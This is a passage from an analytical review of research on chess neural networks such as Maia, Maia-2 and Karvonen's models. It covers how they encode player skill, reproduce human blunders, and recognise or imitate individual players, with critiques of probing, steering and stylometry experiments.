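As suggested earlier, a probe can find information the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and then probed for tense in new sentences. With one network design, the probe was right 83% of the time, the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When they started the word representations from random values, accuracy with that design fell to 61%, still above chance. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded properties that were pure noise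 for the task.

Karvonen's networks are less exposed to this problem because they were trained from random values. The untrained control also controls for whatever a probe can read from the raw text. But information about strength could still be a by-product of training. To predict moves, a network has to represent facts such as a queen lost without compensation or an exposed king, and these are more common in games between weak players. A probe could combine such facts to classify players' strength accurately even if the network never combines them itself.

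The probe may also be detecting the general level of play in a game rather than White's strength. Games between players with very unequal ratings are rare on Lichess, so Black's blunders are nearly as good a clue to White's rating as White's own. The probe would therefore work even if the network had no separate estimate of either player's strength.

Maia-2's choice of move often did not reflect facts about the board that Jiao and colleagues could read from its internal states. At the rating settings where it did not yet find the best move, 93.7% of its predicted moves did not address the fact in question, as moving or defending a threatened piece would. The study covered only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, so the rate in ordinary positions is probably lower.

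A similar gap appears in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) compares the features used by a probe that predicts truthfulness from the internal states of Google's Gemma with the features that drive the model's output. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%.

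### Adding and subtracting strength

To test whether the networks use what the strength probe found, Karvonen changed their internal states, as Belinkov (2021) recommends in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's weaknesses. Karvonen averaged the network's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a contrastive vector. Adding 0.1 times this vector to the internal states at layers 11 to 15 of the larger network should push its predictions towards strong play, and subtracting it should push them towards weak play.

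The network then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest Stockfish, some from the normal starting position and some from a board reached by 20 random moves. Stockfish had a smaller search budget than in the earlier test, and the unmodified networks scored slightly higher.

| Network and start | Unmodified | Strength added | Strength subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
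| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The collapse after subtraction is the least informative result, because almost any disturbance makes a chess program play worse. Karvonen found that over 98% of the moves remained legal, which rules out the crudest damage but not subtler kinds. A comparison with a random vector of the same size would have helped, but Karvonen reports none. Jiao and colleagues included this kind of control when they amplified features of Maia-2 linked to particular chess facts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

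Improvement is much harder to attribute to damage. From the normal starting position, the gains are small (3 and 5 points) and somewhat inflated, because Karvonen tried several strengths and sets of layers and reported the best. The average rating in the training games was 1690, above the network's own level, so there may have been little room to improve by predicting a stronger player. But noise doesn't explain the gains from the random positions, where the larger network's score rose by a factor of 2.6 and the smaller one's doubled.

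The mixture formula suggests why the random boards left so much room for improvement. In an archive of human games, players who have made senseless moves are nearly always weak, so the best prediction after twenty random moves is more weak play. The network could play better, and adding the vector partly offset its low estimate of the player's skill. As a check, Karvonen applied the strength probe to 4,000 games with random starts, and it labelled 99.4% of them as weak. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and might label anything strange as weak.

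Karvonen also built a vector from the probe's weights, and states that the contrastive vector did better in every test. The published win rates support this only for adding strength. On random boards, the smaller network won 24.7% of games with the probe's vector and 31.3% with the contrastive vector, while the larger network won 42.2% and 43.2%. For subtracting strength, the probe's vector lowered the win rates more than the contrastive vector did, to 3.8% and 7.9%.

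A plausible explanation for the result for added strength is that a probe gives little weight to a number that differs between strong and weak players but also varies a lot for other reasons, whereas the contrastive vector follows the difference between the averages regardless of that other variation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this difference and explains why the better direction for reading a concept may not be the better one for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that, in four language models, restricting a probe to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probe's median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

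The interventions show that the information separating strong from weak games also affects how well the network plays, which is fairly good evidence that the network uses it. They don't show that the vector represents the player's strength rather than the quality of play in the game so far. The difference matters little for the mixture formula, because the quality of play so far is the evidence about strength. But Karvonen measured only win rates, so a network that scores 11.9% might be playing like a human beginner or merely playing badly, as the weakened engines did. If the vector changes an estimate of skill, adding it should also make the network better at predicting the moves of players rated above 2050, and subtracting it should make the network better at predicting the moves of players rated below 1550.

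### Seven tables of counts

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* also infers skill from moves, but with a much simpler program built on n-gram models, which here are tables of how often each move followed the four moves before it. The program has seven tables, one for each skill group, each built from between half a million and three million games. To classify a new game, it adds up the surprisal, −log p, of every move under each table and picks the skill group whose table gives the lowest total. The lowest total surprisal means the highest probability for the whole sequence, so this is Bayes' rule with all seven groups equally likely at the start.

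On test sets of 1,000 games per group, the program identified the group correctly in 31.7% of games after 16 half-moves (eight moves by each side), compared with about 14% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower after 100 half-moves.

| Average rating of the two players | 16 half-moves | 100 half-moves |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1000 | 37.2% | 22.3% |
| 1000–1400 | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| 1400–1600 | 23.3% | 23.9% |
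| 1600–1800 | 24.5% | 27.9% |
| 1800–2000 | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| 2000–2250 | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| 2250 and above | 43.3% | 15.3% |
| All groups | 31.7% | 26.8% |

More evidence should make a correct Bayesian estimate better on average, so the fall means that the tables' probabilities become inaccurate after the opening. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* attributes this to novices moving erratically and experts departing from common patterns. But the tables themselves may be at fault. Most sequences of moves in the middle of a game are new, and a table built from fewer games handles new sequences worse, so it can do worse than another group's table even on games from its own group. The three groups whose accuracy fell are those rated below 1000 and above 2000, where Lichess has the fewest players.

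By the definition used here, these tables have an internal player representation, because the seven running totals carry information about the players' level and determine which table makes the next prediction. The definition does not require this information to be rich. It is still odd to say that the tables model a player, since they contain no board or rules and sometimes predict illegal moves. Most of what the program has learned about people is which openings they prefer at each level, and even that describes the two players together, because the labels average their ratings.

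The researchers sorted the training games by rating before building the tables, so the program was given the skill groups and only had to apply them. Karvonen's networks had no skill labels and learned to distinguish strong from weak play by predicting characters.

A table of counts would also be a stronger baseline for Karvonen's classification result than an untrained network. His probe read the network's states after turn 25, when the whole opening was already in the text, and the first eight moves alone are a good indication of skill level. Some of the probe's 90.5% accuracy may therefore come from knowledge of openings. The random-board games are better evidence that the skill direction matters beyond the opening, since the network can't rely on familiar openings there.

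Knowing the group helped the tables predict moves, though less than the reported 39.1% gain suggests. That figure counts a prediction as correct if the move played was among the program's top three. For the single most likely move, the improvement was at most 6.6%, and halfway through the 100 half-moves it was close to zero. The benchmark was also weak, since it used whichever table was most confident, regardless of the game's level.

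### What earlier positions reveal

Maia-3 allows a different test because it receives the ratings and the earlier positions separately. If the ratings contained all the information about the players, the earlier positions could help only by providing information about something else. Monroe and colleagues trained versions of their 5-million-parameter network that differed only in how many past positions they received.

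| Past positions in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The 1.4-point gain from seven past positions is well outside the margin of error and shrinks steadily as ratings rise. Monroe and colleagues take this as a sign that past positions provide information about the player, which would help most with the inconsistent play of weaker players. They also cite earlier work in which a network identified players from a few of their games, a harder task than judging their strength.

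The same gain could come from information that has nothing to do with who the player is. People often answer the last move, by recapturing a piece or stepping out of an attack, and a single board position doesn't show what that move was. They also carry out plans over several moves, so a knight that has just taken the first half of a familiar route will probably take the second half. Monroe and colleagues mention plans when they explain why they included history. Both habits could be stronger in weak players, who may look at little beyond the latest threat or the plan they started with. Earlier positions could also help because they sometimes show whether a king has already moved, and so whether castling is still allowed, which a single position in Maia-3's input doesn't show.

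The lack of any gain from 31 positions favours these rival explanations. As the example with odds showed, evidence about a stable trait builds up with every move, so four times as much history should improve an estimate of the player. Evidence of the last threat and the current plan is mostly in the latest few positions. The argument isn't conclusive, because the ratings already supply most of what a long history would reveal about strength, and a network this small may be unable to extract finer traits from 31 boards.

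Researchers could test the network with only one past position. If that gives most of the 1.4 points, the network is mainly using the last move. To test for information about the player, they could replace the history with positions from another game by the same person. Those positions can't reveal the current plan or the last threat, so any gain over positions from a stranger with the same rating would have to come from information about the player.

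## How the networks reproduce human mistakes

The claim that a chess network reproduces human mistakes can mean three things. The network may predict that a player is about to make a mistake, predict the particular wrong move, or arrive at that move for the same reason as the player. In the sample game from Lichess, a network could predict that White was about to blunder without giving b3 an unusually high probability. Even a network that predicted b3 exactly might, as explained earlier, be modeling White's oversight without making the same one.

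### Predicting that a blunder is coming

Alongside Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances, using a table of how often Lichess players had won from positions with each evaluation. A move counted as a blunder if it cost the mover at least 10 percentage points. Lichess has a formula that does a similar job:

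W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Here c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, from the mover's side. By this formula, b3 cut White's winning chance from 0.49 to 0.18. In a level position, a move that lowers the evaluation by about 1.1 pawns is a blunder, but for a player who is ten pawns ahead, the drop has to be almost five pawns.

The training set held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, all from games with Stockfish evaluations. Like the Maia data, it left out the fastest games and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The test set had 9 million moves of each kind, so random guessing would be right half the time. Some programs received only the board, while others also received what a spectator could know, such as the players' ratings, the time left on each clock and the engine's evaluation.

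| Program | Board only | Board and spectator's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among simple decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Plain neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network modelled on AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest learned from only 3 million moves, which may partly explain its lower accuracy. The best network is well above chance, but the balanced test makes it look more useful than it would be during a game, where most moves are not blunders. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder, and the network classifies 71.7% of both blunders and other moves correctly. In 1,000 moves it would flag about 72 of the 100 blunders and 255 of the 900 other moves, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

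The position alone raises the network's accuracy from 50% to 67.7%, and adding information about the players, the clocks and the evaluation raises it by only four more points. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, had found something similar with a stricter definition of error. They used positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They counted as a blunder any move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so the definition did not depend on an engine's judgment.

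Anderson and colleagues described the difficulty of a position by the number of legal moves and the number of those that are blunders. In 24.6 million positions from an online chess server, players generally blundered more often when more of their moves were blunders. When only one move was safe, the blunder rate rose with the number of wrong moves. Measures of difficulty predicted errors significantly better than the player's rating or the time available did.

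Neither count contains any information about the players. A program that picked moves at random would also blunder more often in positions where most moves lose. A network can therefore predict blunders fairly well by learning which positions are dangerous, and needs to learn much less about who is playing. Success at this task is thus only weak evidence that a network models players, though the gain from adding facts about the players and their clocks suggests that these matter too.

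McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also had networks predict whether more than 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered, using positions that had occurred more than ten times. The best network was right in 76.9% of cases. This may have been easier than predicting one player's blunder because individual mistakes are partly chance, and pooling many players averages much of that out. However, the scores for the two tasks come from different kinds of position, since the repeated ones are nearly all from the opening or the endgame.

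They tried to predict blunders with the move-prediction networks, with poor results. They report that the specialised networks did far better but give no figures or explanation. One difficulty is that calculating the chance of a blunder means adding up the probabilities of all the losing moves, and training a network to predict moves doesn't require it to identify which ones lose. For example, if a network gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each of six losing moves 0.10, its top choice is the best move, but its probabilities imply a 60% chance of a blunder.

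### Predicting the particular mistake

All the systems predict mistakes less well than good moves. A position often has one good move and many bad ones, and players who go wrong choose different bad ones. Maia predicts mistakes better than Leela does, which is the basic evidence that it predicts particular errors, and Maia-2 improved on Maia. For a large set of positions, Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the 1900 Maia network gave to the move the person played. Maia-2's probability was usually higher, most clearly for errors and blunders. Some of that advantage probably comes from the choice of the 1900 network for the comparison, because Maia-2 receives each player's rating, whereas the 1900 network predicts a strong club player's move even when a beginner is playing.

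Maia-2 also shows the rating at which a predicted mistake disappears. Tang and colleagues call a position *transitional* if the model's top choice switches once, from a worse move to the best one, as the rating input rises. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2 switches at a rating input of 1500. The puzzle is also rated 1500, but Lichess rates puzzles on a separate scale, so the agreement may be partly luck.

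The gap between Maia-2 and the nine Maia networks in the share of transitional positions depends on the players' ratings. In games between players rated below 1600, the share was 22.6% for Maia-2 and 13.3% for the Maia networks, but in games between players rated above 2000 the shares were nearly equal, at 21.7% and 20.5%. By this measure, Maia-2 is therefore more coherent mostly at the levels where people make the most mistakes. The blunder rate of its predicted moves also falls smoothly as the rating input rises.

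A position is classed as transitional based on the network's predictions, which real players may not match. They might start finding the right move at a rating of 1300 or 1700 instead of 1500, or weak players might mostly choose a different wrong move from the one Maia-2 predicts. The accuracy scores are evidence against large errors of this kind on average, but they can't confirm the prediction for any single position, because most positions occur only once.

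### Checking for known human biases

A network that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people should also share their habits. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for several habits described in *Invisible Chess Moves*, a 2012 book by Yochanan Afek and Emmanuel Neiman about good moves that players overlook. According to the book, people favour forcing moves such as captures and checks, follow classroom rules such as castling early, prefer advancing to retreating, and notice moves in the centre more readily than moves on the flanks.

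Shoresh and Loewenstein had the 1900 Maia network and a Leela network, both without search, play as a team against Stockfish. At each turn, the team played one of the two networks' suggestions, chosen at random. They collected 10,000 positions in which the networks disagreed and compared the kinds of move each suggested. Maia suggested more captures, more checks and more castling, and it moved knights, bishops and queens more often. Leela suggested more flank moves. These differences fit the documented biases. But Maia suggested backward moves about as often as Leela did, so it did not show the documented reluctance to retreat.

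The comparison is between two programs, Maia and Leela, and includes no human players. Even if Maia captures more often than Leela, it might still capture more or less often than a person rated 1900. The comparison also did not show that Maia is reluctant to retreat. Maia may not have learned this reluctance, or Leela may share it.

The measure also doesn't quite fit the biases, which concern good moves that people miss. A player can retreat often and still overlook the one retreat that wins. A better test would take positions where the best move is a retreat and compare how often the Maia network and players rated 1900 find it. For now, the result supports only the conclusion that training on human games made Maia's choice of moves recognisably human in some ways.

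### Encoded knowledge and used knowledge

The main evidence on whether a network makes a mistake for the same reason a human player does comes from Jiao and colleagues, who probed Maia-2 and retrained its last layer. They wanted to know whether a low rating input changes the knowledge the network encodes, so that its internal states no longer represent that a knight is under attack, or changes only how the network uses that knowledge.

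They started with 2.28 million transitional positions and kept the 1.15 million in which Maia-2's move at the lowest rating setting was a blunder, by the same 10-point threshold. They tested 172 facts about the board, 128 of which concern control of a single square, for example whether the opponent attacks the player's piece on e4 with more pieces than defend it. The rest cover the safety of kings and queens, forks (one piece attacking two others), pins, possible captures on certain squares, and structural features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one of these facts that the low-rating move did not.

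They trained the probes on equal numbers of positions with and without each fact, so guessing would score 50%, and the probes scored 96%. A typical fact's score varied by only about 0.6 points across the eleven rating settings. Even in the least favourable transfer, probes trained at the highest setting scored about 93% on states from the lowest. A low rating evidently shifts the internal states a little without removing the facts.

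The probes alone don't show that Maia-2 contains the right move in any useful sense. Whether a pawn attacks a knight follows directly from the positions of the pieces, which are in the network's input, and Jiao and colleagues report no probe on an untrained network for comparison. A novice looking at the board also has all the information needed to see the threat and can still miss it. The more important question is whether the network's states are close to producing a better move.

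### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they retrained the output layer, which holds 8.2% of Maia-2's adjustable numbers, to choose the best move at every rating setting. Second, they amplified internal features using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that best signalled a given fact, or random features as a control, multiplied them by between 2 and 20, and let Maia-2 finish its computation. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions kept out of training.

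| Rating setting | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the layer almost removes the difference between low and high rating settings, and most of the gain did not require low-rating states. When Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on states from the highest setting, the network still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at settings below 1200.

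Amplifying the relevant features helped less, but far more than amplifying random ones. At settings where Maia-2 had not yet found the best move, it also cut the blunder rate of the predicted moves from 52.5% to 32.1%, while amplifying random features cut it only to 47.3%. The probes' accuracy in detecting the facts changed by an average of 0.86 points, which supports the idea that the intervention changed how Maia-2 used the facts and left their encoding largely alone.

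### How far the result reaches

The selection of positions affects the results considerably. The study includes only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting, so that setting necessarily scores zero. The 14.4% must therefore come entirely from the next setting, 1100 to 1199, and does not measure how often Maia-2 finds good moves at low ratings in general. The study also excludes positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting. Missing knowledge is most likely in those positions, so the study could hardly have found it there.

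The selection also supplies the retraining target, a best move that Maia-2 already predicts at its highest rating setting. The experiment therefore tests whether the low-rating states can produce the moves that the network predicts when its rating input is high. It can't reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the network's predictions at any setting.

A more serious problem is that the 82.8% comes from 71 separate output layers rather than one improved layer. Jiao and colleagues trained a layer for each fact that had enough suitable positions, and tested it on positions where the best move acts on that fact. For example, when the fact is that an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders, the best move will usually be a capture on e5. A layer could score well by favouring any move that ends on e5, while making little use of the internal states. At least 43 of the 71 facts must name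 a particular square, because 144 of the full set of 172 do.

The retrained layers did worse on average than the unmodified one on positions selected for other facts, at every band above the lowest. This rules out a general improvement in play, and Jiao and colleagues interpret it as a sign that each layer had learned to use one kind of knowledge. But a layer that had learned the shortcut of favouring moves to e5 would also fail on those positions. The study doesn't include training the same layers without access to the position's internal states, a test that would show how much of the 82.8% the shortcut explains.

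The feature experiment is less exposed to this objection because it leaves the output layer unchanged, but it shares a weakness with the retraining. In both cases the researchers know which fact the best move depends on and choose an intervention that suits it. This is a bit like a coach pointing at the threatened knight and asking the pupil to look again. Many beginners would then find the right move, but that wouldn't show that they had been playing below their knowledge.

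Jiao and colleagues chose the 172 facts because a program can read them off the current board. None requires looking ahead, but many human mistakes come from missing a reply two or three moves later. Stockfish's evaluation depends on future moves, and Tang and colleagues' probes recovered it less well at low settings, so some knowledge may weaken there even though the simple facts remain.

Evidence from Maia-3 also suggests that the rating affects more than the final choice among conclusions the network has already reached. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports an experiment that switched off each of the network's 128 attention units in turn and measured how much a given move's score changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the units that mattered for knight forks moved deeper into the network, by 0.88 of a layer on average.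 The units that mattered for moves that simply lose a piece also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer, even though these moves became less likely. At least in Maia-3, then, a low rating changes the computation itself. This is compatible with Jiao and colleagues' probes, since a network can process the same facts differently.

### Why weak play need not mean a weak mind

These experiments show at least that a network that plays weakly may still have the knowledge to play better. Poor results under one setting may therefore understate a system's abilities. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about language models, but stress that they have not shown the same mechanism, or any deliberate concealment, in those models.

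The result shows that a network can blunder like a beginner without seeing the board as a beginner does. This removes the most natural argument that such networks simulate players. Maia-2 may just have learned that players at this level often leave such pieces hanging. Jiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about simulated students, which teachers might use to try out lessons. A simulated student that makes the same mistakes as a real one may still have knowledge that the real student lacks.

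Maia-2 may still resemble a beginner, because nobody knows what is in a beginner's mind at the moment of a blunder. Players often see their mistake as soon as they let go of the piece, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it in time. If most novices are like that, a network that encodes a threat but does not use it in choosing a move resembles them more than one that never encoded the threat.

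Game records can't settle this, but an experimenter could show novices the positions from the study, let them choose a move, and then ask whether any of their pieces was under attack. If they answered correctly about as often as the probes do, then humans and Maia-2 would share the gap between knowledge and play. If they mostly missed the attack, Maia-2 would be making the same blunders for a different reason.

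## Recognising and imitating individual players

Maia-2 does not distinguish between two players rated 1500, even if one always attacks and the other trades pieces at every chance. Style here means whatever distinguishes players of equal rating, including favourite openings, recurring mistakes and a taste for attack.

Recognising a player means identifying which of several candidates played a given set of games. Imitating a player means predicting what that person will do in a new position. A program can do one without the other. Someone who always starts with the same odd pawn move is easy to recognise, but that habit doesn't help predict how they play an endgame.

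### Recognising a player from the moves

Behavioural stylometry identifies people from their decisions, much as the older practice of stylometry attributes texts to authors by their wording. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from software that recognises speakers by voice. Their network converts each of a player's moves into 320 numbers, using the board before and after the move. A transformer then combines the moves of one game into a game vector of 512 numbers, and the average of a player's game vectors is the player vector. To identify who played a set of games, the program computes a player vector from those games and picks the candidate whose vector points in the most similar direction.

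Each training step uses twenty games by each of forty players. The penalty is again −ln p, where p is now the probability the network gives to the right player among the forty. Reducing this penalty makes the network's representations of one player's games more alike and those of different players' games less alike. The training data were 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000.

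In the main test, the network had to identify 578 target players from a pool of 2,844 candidates. None of the targets had appeared in training. For each target, it had 100 of that player's games to compare with 100 other games by each candidate, all starting from move 15. The baseline in the table is a much simpler program that records only the player's first five moves in the part of the game it receives.

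| Candidates | Part of the game | Network | Five-move baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 | whole game | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| 2,844 | from move 15 | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| 9,465 | from move 15 | 73.7% | 17.1% |
| 41,184 | from move 15 | 54.0% | 8.5% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | from move 15 | 30.8% | 3.9% |

Random guessing among 2,844 players would be right 0.04% of the time. The network was no more accurate on players from its training set (85.3%), so it had learned what distinguishes players in general instead of memorising particular ones. It was much less accurate on top-ranked players, who are far stronger than anyone in the training data and whose games were played at all speeds.

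By the definition above, this is recognition of style only if it works between players of equal strength, and it does. The network was right 96.8% of the time among 340 players rated in the 1700s and 92.6% of the time among 487 players rated in the 1800s. It scored 95.3% on a pool of 400 players with mixed ratings, so differences in strength evidently contributed little.

### How much the opening gives away

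Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them for years, which is why the five-move baseline does so well on whole games. Starting at move 15 removes the memorised moves, but the position still reflects them, especially in the pawn structure. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues plotted vectors for the top-ranked players, computed only from later moves, the points still grouped by the player's preferred first move.

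They also trained a network only on moves from move 15 onwards. It identified 39% of 232 players, compared with 99% for the main network on the same task. They conclude that the main network probably uses what it learned about openings when it processes later moves. Some of the gap may be due to the smaller training set. An accuracy of 39% is still ninety times the chance rate, but this network could also use pawn structures left over from the opening. The experiment therefore doesn't separate how players make decisions from the positions their openings lead to. A cleaner test would compare different players' choices in the same unfamiliar positions.

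### Training a copy of one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built programs that imitate individual players. They took the Maia network for 1900-rated players and continued its training on one person's games, a procedure called fine-tuning. Starting instead from the Maia network nearest to the person's own rating made little difference, but the amount of data mattered a lot.

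| Games by the player | Nearest Maia network | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The gain of 4 to 5 points mentioned earlier therefore applies to players with at least 20,000 games. At 5,000 games the gain is 1.8 points, and at 1,000 the copy is worse than the network it started from, probably because it overfits the small sample. The gain persisted throughout the game, although by the fifteenth move only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the player's training games, so memorised positions don't explain it.

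Models that imitate individual players can also be used to identify them. To find out who had played a set of games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran the models of 400 players on the games and chose the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
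|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

An advantage of a few percentage points in accuracy can identify one player among 400 because the games contain so many moves. If a copy correctly predicts 55% of its own player's moves and the other copies predict 50%, then over 100 games, or roughly 4,000 moves after the opening, the right copy should lead any rival by about 200 correct predictions. If the moves are independent, chance typically shifts that lead by only about 45, so a rival will hardly ever come out ahead. In one game of 40 moves, the expected lead is 2 and chance shifts it by about 4.5, so a single game is nearly useless for identifying the player.

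McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the right copy is more accurate than the others by a factor of 1 + ε, then to find the right one of n players with probability at least 1 − δ it is enough to have

m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

moves. With ε = 0.1, 400 players and 90% certainty, this comes to about 20,000 moves, or 500 games. The guarantee is cautious, as the results with 100 games show.

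The copies identified players slightly better from their blunders alone (98.9%) than from all their moves (98.3%). McIlroy-Young and colleagues take this to mean that mistakes are the most distinctive moves. The difference amounts to two or three players out of 400, so I would not rely on it. Still, the copies did about as well with blunders alone, which by the researchers' count were only about 35% of the moves, so players' mistakes do appear to be distinctive.

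The stylometry network recognises players better than the models trained to imitate individual players, but it can't imitate anyone because it can't predict moves. When both methods were tested on the same 400 players, using only moves from move 15 onward, the stylometry network recognised 95.3% of them and the imitation models 55.2%.

### Learning a player from twenty games

Few people have played enough games to be imitated this way. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their system, Maia4All, needs about twenty games from a player.

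Maia4All starts from Maia-2. Tang and colleagues chose the 100 most active players in each of Maia-2's eleven rating bands as prototypes, gave each of these 1,100 players a separate embedding, and trained the embeddings together with the rest of the network on up to about 2,500 games per player. To add a new player, they freeze the network and adjust only that player's embedding. The embedding's starting values matter because there is so little data on the new player. A second network, the prototype matching network, estimates from the new player's moves which prototypes they resemble, and the new embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings.

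They tested the method on 110 players who were not prototypes.

| Method | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the player's rating | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with an embedding fitted to the player | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Prototype-trained network, starting from the rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototype-trained network, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Choosing similar prototypes is easier than predicting moves, which is why twenty games help so much. Matching alone, without further fitting, gave 51.7%, compared with 50.1% for the same network with a starting point based on rating. The method still requires long histories from 1,100 other players.

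Some of the gain from personal embeddings may reflect a player's strength rather than style. Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings and found that these lay roughly along a line from weak to strong players, with individual variation around it. A personal embedding can therefore correct a rough estimate of strength, particularly in the open-ended bands below 1100 and above 2000.

The matching network can also identify players from their games. Given twenty games, it picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. The candidates were the prototypes it had trained on, so this task is easier than recognising players it had not seen in training.

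### Thousands of players in one network

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, combined recognition and imitation for 47,864 chess players. They froze a move-prediction network and added 32 small sets of adjustments that all players share. Each player has a style vector of 256 numbers, which sets how strongly each adjustment applies to different parts of the network's computation. To recognise someone, the program fits a new style vector to 100 games by an unidentified player and looks for the closest stored vector.

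The method identified the right player in 94.4% of cases among all 47,864 players, and in 87.6% among 10,000 players absent from training. These tests used whole games, including openings, so the results aren't comparable with the 54% accuracy among 41,184 players, which used only moves from move 15 onward. Adding the style vectors raised average move-matching accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. The frozen network received only the board, without ratings, so part of that gain comes from the vectors capturing players' strength.

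Vectors fitted to separate batches of one person's games were far more alike than vectors of different people. Averaging two players' vectors gave nearly the same result as fitting one vector to their combined games. Omi and colleagues also took the average vector of players who make unusually good use of a pair of bishops, subtracted the average of all players, and added the difference to 2,000 other vectors. The resulting models used their bishops more, and their play changed modestly in other respects. In Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, the method identified players among 2,000 candidates 86.7% of the time.

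Grandmasters are harder to imitate. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 embeddings to 16 leading players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov, but average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style and propose comparing the distributions of the player's and the model's moves. They compress the boards before and after each move into a point on a 15 by 15 grid, then measure the difference between the two distributions of points on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

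On this scale, each player's held-out games were within 0.069 of their other games and at least 0.101 from anyone else's. Adding tree search to the model improved its average score from 0.141 to 0.101, but its accuracy in predicting the player's moves fell to 26.3%, so the best-scoring version may not be the best likeness. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and compression may simply smooth the distributions.

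Newer research examines whether models of individuals still behave like those individuals when they interact with each other. *Amadeus* (2026) describes a test that trains the models separately on data excluding all interactions within a group, then combines them and compares their simulated interactions with the real ones.

### Hard cases for the idea of style

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* splits players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. The average vectors of a player's two sets of games were as far apart as those of different people. A recogniser could therefore mistake a player who switches openings for someone else, even if the player still makes decisions in the same way. To find out whether the style has changed, one could train a model on the player's king's pawn games and see whether it predicts their queen's pawn games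 better than models of other players with the same rating do. If it does, some of the player's style carries over between the openings.

Two pupils of the same coach may be hard to tell apart, because they may share openings, plans and even bad habits that distinguish them from everyone else but not from each other. Style in the sense used here therefore depends on which players are being compared. A network might separate both pupils from a crowd and still confuse them. If only one is on the list of candidates, it may well assign the other's games to that player, because the stylometry method always returns the nearest candidate. None of these data sets records who coached whom, so the closest evidence comes from Sogliuzzo and colleagues, who found that several players from similar eras had similar distributions and warn that some apparent style may be the opening theory of the time.

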